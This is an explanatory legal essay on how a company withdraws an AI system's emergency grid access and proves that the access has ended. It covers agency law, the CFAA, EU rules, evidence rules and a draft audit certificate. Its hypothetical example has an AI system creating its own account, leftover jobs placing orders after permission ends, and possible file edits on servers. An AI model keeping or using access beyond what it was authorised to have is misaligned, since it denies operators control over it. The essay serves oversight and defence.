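Agency law covers cases where one person, the principal, authorizes another, the agent, to act on their behalf. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often follow, a principal can normally revoke an agent's authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends, without any message, once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer wants the action. An engineer who received special powers for the storm would probably lose them when the repairs were finished, even if the engineer's account stayed open.

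An AI system is not a legal agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control, and that software cannot agree to anything. A court would more likely treat the system as the company's tool, so the company's decision should end the system's permission whether or not the system receives a message.

Outsiders may still be able to rely on the old permission after it ends. Under the Restatement, a principal can be bound by "apparent authority" if a third party reasonably believes that somebody has authority and the belief comes from something the principal did. Apparent authority continues after the real authority ends, until the belief stops being reasonable. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man had to pay a trader who didn't know that the man's mental illness had ended his agent's authority.

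Suppose the power company withdraws the AI system's permission at noon on Tuesday and tells only its own staff. On Wednesday, a leftover job orders two repair crews for $6,000. The contractor accepted such orders throughout the storm and has no reason to doubt this one, so the company will probably have to pay. The company could object that software cannot have apparent authority, but the contractor has two other arguments. Under the Restatement, a company can be liable if it knows that others hold a mistaken belief about its agent and takes no reasonable steps to correct it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, also allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviews it.

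Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, however, the supposed agent's own acts are never enough to establish agency. If the AI system had found a helicopter company by itself and claimed to be the power company's dispatcher, the helicopter company would have to point to something the power company did. A working company email address might be enough, which is another reason to close the system's mailbox.

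The company should therefore notify every outside party that dealt with the AI system and keep the dated replies. The notice makes it hard for a contractor to claim that it relied on an order from the system, but the order can still arrive unless the company changes the credential or blocks the request.

### A contract that revokes an AI agent's authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way for the legal and technical steps to happen together. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an organization enters each AI agent in an independent registry under the name of a legally responsible person or company. Contracts set out what the agent may do, in clauses that a computer can check. Each participating organization runs a gateway, called a legal interlock, that checks an agent's credential and the relevant clauses before each action.

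When the responsible person or a trigger in the contract revokes the agent's authority, a central service sends the revocation to the gateways and invalidates every credential the agent passed to other agents. The system records when the authority ended in law and when the agent could no longer act, so the parties can measure the gap. Their contract can assign any losses in between and make the recorded revocation count as notice, which would settle the dispute over the $6,000 in advance.

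Blycha and colleagues claim that revocation "does not depend (or does not wholly depend) on the AI agent's cooperation". This is true where every route passes through a participating gateway. A gateway that has received the revocation notice refuses the request, whatever the agent does. If the notice never arrives, the gateway accepts the credential only until it expires.

The claim is much weaker for the access in the power company's example. The account the AI system created has an ordinary password on an ordinary server, which would not check the registry. A scheduled task inside a substation could run without passing through any gateway. The paper acknowledges a similar gap for agents created outside AULA. They have no AULA credential to revoke, and only participating organizations will refuse them. AULA therefore relies on the cooperation of everyone who controls a place where the agent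 could act, rather than on the agent's cooperation.

The contract can also delay revocation, which takes effect only after any agreed period for fixing a breach has passed. A 48-hour period would be dangerous if the agent could switch power lines. The paper allows the agent's powers to be narrowed instead of ended, and the parties could agree on an immediate halt for dangerous actions.

Blycha and colleagues describe their statements about preventing failures as design claims that still need a formal specification and a threat model, which would have to cover a gateway that forges or hides its own records. Simulations are under way, but the paper includes no results. Whether a registry entry counts as notice to outsiders who signed no contract would depend on new legislation.

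### Emergency orders that end before the credential does

US emergency orders for the electric grid have legal time limits. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order companies to generate power, deliver it or temporarily connect their equipment. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after at most 90 days. Section 215A covers grid security emergencies, such as a cyberattack or a geomagnetic storm, and orders under it expire after at most 15 days. The secretary can renew both kinds, but the president must make a new written finding for each renewal under section 215A.

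Suppose a company connects its AI system to a neighboring utility under a 15-day order and gives the system a certificate valid for a year. If nobody renews the order, the legal basis for the connection ends on day 15, but the certificate can work for another 350 days. Neither section requires anyone to cancel the certificate.

The company could make the certificate expire with the order, but the system might then lose access while the emergency continues. Emergency orders are sometimes renewed. In May 2025, the Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available, and it issued new orders in August and November. A company whose order is renewed should issue a new certificate each time, so that somebody has to decide whether the AI system still needs the connection.

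### Using access after permission has ended

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized, and it allows victims to sue. The power company decides who may use its own servers, so the law matters mainly when its AI system still has access to someone else's computers, such as the contractor's dispatch system.

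In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had let a company called Power use their Facebook accounts. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords voluntarily. Power's access after the letter was therefore unauthorized. The same court ruled in *United States v. Nosal* that year that former employees whose access had been revoked could not get around this by using a current employee's login, so having a working password does not by itself amount to having permission.

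The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) makes this less certain. A police sergeant searched a license-plate database in return for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorized access, because the law covers entering areas of a computer that are off limits, not misusing areas a person may enter. It left open whether only technical barriers can put an area off limits, or whether contracts and policies can too.

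If the contractor emails the power company to withdraw permission but leaves the password active, the contractor could cite *Power Ventures* and argue that the email ended the power company's right to access the system. The power company could cite *Van Buren* and answer that its access was still open because the password worked. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook had blocked some of Power's internet addresses as well as sending a letter, so the case does not fully settle whether a letter alone is enough. The contractor would be in a stronger position if it both sent the email and changed the password.

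The law also requires intent, which an AI system cannot have in the legal sense. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about Perplexity's AI assistant, which shops on Amazon for its users. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person," concluded that the users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers, and therefore lifted an order that had restricted Perplexity (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

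The court limited its ruling to this law and these facts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) attributes the result to the lack of direct communication between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that a supplier with direct connections might get a different result. The power company runs the AI system itself and connects it directly to the contractor, so the company would struggle to argue that somebody else was the user.

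The contractor would still have to show that a person at the power company acted intentionally. That would be easier if an auditor had reported the leftover job and the company had ignored the report. If nobody knew about the job, the computer-crime law may not apply, which could seem to reward a company for not looking. The contractor could still sue for negligence or breach of contract, though. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made this kind of harm foreseeable, so a responsible director could not approve an AI agent without a way to revoke its authority. They also cite a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

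Lawsuits against AI developers can avoid the problem of machine intent by focusing on what people did. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and other alleged incidents. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

Zhang and Xu (2026) use an economic model in *Delegation Rights* to argue for a different rule. A user's AI agent would get protected access to a platform only if the user could revoke the agent's authority and others could audit it. The platform could refuse any other agent. Proof of revocation would then become a condition of getting access.

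### Who must remove the access

In the mandatory US electricity standards, most deadlines for withdrawing access apply when people leave or change jobs. Four EU laws are broader in some respects, but none was written for emergency access by an AI system.

| Law | Who has duties | Relevant duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI systems | Keep automatic logs and let people stop the system | Whether the system's credentials still work |
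| NIS2 | Larger organizations in important sectors, including electricity | Control access and keep track of systems | How soon emergency access must end |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Withdraw access without undue delay once it is unnecessary | Companies outside finance |
| GDPR | Organizations that handle personal data | Have suppliers delete or return the data when their service ends | Access that involves no personal data |

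The AI Act's high-risk category includes AI systems used as safety components in supplying electricity. A system that only drafts work orders probably falls outside it, but one that switches lines might not. By granting emergency access, the night shift could give a system a more dangerous job than the one its supplier assessed. The user of a high-risk system must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

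NIS2 is a directive, so each EU country puts it into national law. It requires covered organizations to have access control policies, and their management must approve and oversee the security measures. A more detailed regulation requires cloud companies, managed service providers and some other digital businesses to keep a register of access rights and to limit the scope and duration of outsiders' access. The power company's cloud supplier may therefore have more specific duties than the power company itself.

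DORA comes closest to requiring that access be withdrawn when an emergency ends. Its technical standards require financial firms to withdraw access "without undue delay" when somebody leaves or when the access is no longer necessary. The standards also cover generic accounts, including generic administrator accounts, so a bank would have trouble arguing that its AI system's login was exempt. Firms must review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical functions. The power company could adopt these rules voluntarily and replace "without undue delay" with a fixed deadline.

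The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies if the AI system handled customers' addresses or repair workers' phone numbers. When a supplier stops processing such data, it must delete or return the data, whichever the customer chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. A supplier could erase every customer record and still have a token that would let it download them again, so the power company should ask for proof that the supplier has both deleted the data and given up its access. The supplier must provide the information needed to show that it has met its duties, and must allow audits.

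### Who has to prove it

In an ordinary US lawsuit, the person who claims that leftover access caused a loss must prove it, usually by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. If the contractor's records show an order from the AI system's account on Wednesday, the contractor has good initial evidence. The power company would then want evidence that its system did not send the order, even though it does not formally carry the burden of proof.

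EU data protection law can put the burden of proof on the organization. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a claim against Bulgaria's tax agency, after hackers had published the data of millions of people. The court held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate, but that a successful attack does not by itself show they were inadequate. An organization that kept careful records of a failed attempt to revoke access may therefore be better able to defend itself than one with no records.

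A company can also take on the burden by signing a statement. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, over signed statements that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Travelers alleged that the company had not used it on the server that attackers later entered. They agreed to cancel the policy. A head of security who certifies that "all access has been removed" runs a similar risk if somebody later finds one account that still works.

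### Proving that something did not happen

Courts regularly accept proof that something did not happen. Under Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use the absence of an entry in a business record for this purpose if the business regularly recorded events of that kind and the other side has not shown that the record is untrustworthy. The UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)*, on North Carolina's versions of the rules, gives the example of a missing sales receipt, which can help prove that an employee never rang up an item before taking it out of the store.

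The same article shows how this reasoning can fail. Its author found no criminal appeals in North Carolina citing either rule, but remembered using both in practice. Appeals are a poor record of what happens in ordinary trials. Similarly, a lack of entries for the AI system on a login server is poor evidence that it has no job running, since a job may never need to log in.

The power company can strengthen the evidence by showing that its log would have recorded a login. For example, an auditor could set up a harmless test login every hour. A 72-hour watch should produce 72 entries. If three are missing, the company cannot treat the absence of other logins in the log as evidence that none occurred during those hours. For the server where the AI system had administrator rights, the company should use a copy of the log that the system could not access.

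Rule 803(10), as published in the U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, allows testimony or a certificate that "a diligent search" failed to find a public record. To use a certificate, a prosecutor must normally give 14 days' notice, and the defendant then has seven days to object. The rule does not cover a private company's logs, but its standard is worth borrowing. A revocation certificate should describe the search so that a reader can judge whether it was diligent.

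### Certifying what a machine recorded

Many computer logs do not need the business records exception to the hearsay rule. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement by a person, so an automatic log entry is not hearsay, as *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) explains. The company mainly has to show that the log is authentic and reliable. The exception still matters for tickets and sign-off forms, because people write them.

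Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to authenticate such a log in writing. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives the example of a web server's record of connections from a hacker's address. A technician certifies that the server records connections accurately and that the exhibit comes from its log. If the other side has fair notice and does not dispute this, the technician does not have to appear in court. The article also lists the entry and exit records of a security system, which could help show who visited a substation to change a password.

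Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. A technician calculates a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the original data and of the copy. Matching hashes show that the copy is accurate, but not that the original was complete or unaltered before it was copied.

A certificate also may not show who used an account. In one case the article describes, a defendant argued that the evidence did not link him to a Facebook account. The court pointed to other evidence, including his own statement to the police that the account was his. Similarly, a certified log would not show whether the engineer or the AI system had used a borrowed login. To tell the two apart, the company would need the AI system's own records or the address of its machine.

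### Evidence that an AI system produced

The auditors might use another AI system to check whether any of ten million log entries came from the withdrawn access. A finding that none did is more like an expert's opinion than a log entry. If a human expert relies on that finding in court, the expert's testimony must meet the reliability standards of Rule 702. No federal rule specifically covers a company offering the finding without an expert.

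Proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap, but the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided in May not to put it forward yet. Under the committee's redraft, the party offering the AI output would normally need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The power company could offer as evidence the share of planted leftovers that the AI system found in a drill.

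The redraft covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it probably wouldn't cover a simple login log. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the higher committee overseeing the federal rules sent the proposal back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

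The committee is also working on a draft rule for fabricated evidence. Today, a company offering a log needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it authentic. Under the draft, if an opponent produced evidence that generative AI had fabricated the log, the company would have to show that the log was more likely authentic than not. Evidence that the AI system had edited other files on the same server might trigger this higher standard, but a vague claim that AI can fake anything would not. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary.

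### Wiping a server without destroying evidence

Rebuilding a server is the best way to remove access that nobody has found, but it can also destroy the evidence of what the AI system did. Once a US company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant information. If it doesn't, and the information is lost and can't be replaced, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a court order measures to repair the harm to the other side. Before the court can tell a jury to assume that the lost information was unfavorable to the company, it must find that the company meant to keep the information from the other side.

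The company can usually meet both needs by copying the server before rebuilding it. A technician records the contents of the server's memory, which a restart would clear, then copies the disk, calculates the hash and stores the copy offline. The copy's scheduled tasks could run again if somebody started it on a connected machine. The copy also contains every password that was on the server, so the company should still replace them all.

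When the AI system is causing harm, there may be no time for a full copy. The company should disconnect the server first and write down why it could not save the memory. A court is more likely to accept an explanation written at the time.

Personal data in the copy creates another conflict, because the GDPR limits how long an organization may keep it. The right to erasure does not apply where an organization needs the data for legal claims, but this exception does not justify keeping everything forever. The company could restrict access to the copy and set a date to review whether it still needs the data. When a supplier's service ends, the company should get the data back and check that it is complete before the supplier deletes its own copy.

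The minimum periods for keeping logs may be too short for a lawsuit. A victim generally has two years to sue under the US computer-crime law, counted from the act or from the discovery of the damage. A company that deleted its logs after the AI Act's six-month minimum could face a claim 18 months later with no record of what its system had done.

### Records that a supplier holds abroad

Suppose the power company is in the US and the contractor keeps its dispatch records with a German cloud company. A US court can order the contractor to produce any records the contractor controls, even if they are abroad. The Supreme Court decided in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that parties do not always have to use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for obtaining evidence abroad, but that courts should consider the other country's interests. If only the German company controls the records and it has no presence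 in the US, the power company may have to use the treaty. A treaty request can take months, and some logs are deleted after 30 days.

The GDPR is a further obstacle because a US court order alone is not enough to justify sending personal data out of the EU, although there is an exception for transfers necessary for legal claims. The German company may want to remove the names of other customers' staff before sending the records, and the auditors would then have to check that the remaining records were still useful.

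Governments can get data from service providers faster, through procedures that a power company cannot use for its own audit. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is. Since August 18, 2026, judges and prosecutors in most EU countries have been able to order service providers in other EU countries to produce electronic evidence in criminal cases, normally within ten days.

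A contract signed before the emergency is more practical. It could require each supplier to start preserving logs as soon as the company asks, keep them for an agreed period, export them in a readable format and provide a technician who can certify them. In civil cases, US rules accept a certificate signed in another country if a false one would expose the signer to criminal penalties there. The contract should also cover the supplier's own suppliers, because a supplier cannot promise to hand over records that only its cloud company can retrieve. ConnectWise, for example, could not see its customers' logs after it was attacked.

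### Wording for an honest certificate

A certificate should show what the company checked and what could still be wrong. The head of security could use the following wording for the access in the storm example, with annexes that name each system and credential.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This certificate covers the AI system's access to the outage-management server and the two substations listed in Annex A. Annex B lists every account, credential, connection and scheduled task that the auditors found there, including one account that the AI system created. |
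| Time | The company withdrew this access at noon on Tuesday. The outage-management software may have accepted existing tokens until 13:05. The company does not certify that access through those tokens ended earlier. |
| Tests | After 13:05 on Tuesday, the auditors tried each old credential in Annex B on every server in Annex A that had accepted it. They used harmless requests from the AI system's usual machine. Each server refused the old credential and accepted a valid one. The auditors did not test switching orders on live equipment. |
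| Window | The auditors watched the logs in Annex C from 13:05 on Tuesday to 13:05 on Friday. They found no successful use of the withdrawn access. Hourly test entries appeared in each log throughout. This period was too short to rule out a hidden job that runs once a month. |
| Exclusions | This certificate does not cover the contractor's dispatch system, which cannot list its pending jobs. The result for that system is indeterminate, and the operations director has accepted the risk. The certificate also does not cover systems outside Annex A, information that the AI system had already read, or access granted after noon on Tuesday. |
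| Responsibility | The signer did not grant or withdraw any of this access. The company will keep the evidence for at least three years. If it finds further access, it will notify everyone who received this certificate within one business day. |

"Found no successful use" is safer than "there was no use", because the auditors can prove the first statement from their records. Adding "to the best of our knowledge" to a claim that all access is gone would not adequately replace the exclusions, because it would not tell the reader what the company had failed to check. The certificate should also name the people who may rely on it. Otherwise, an insurer might treat a document written for the board as a promise about systems that the auditors never examined.

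If the certificate might become evidence in court, the company should attach a separate technical certification for each log in Annex C. The head of security can describe the audit but probably cannot swear to how a substation computer records a login. The technician who maintains that computer may be able to.
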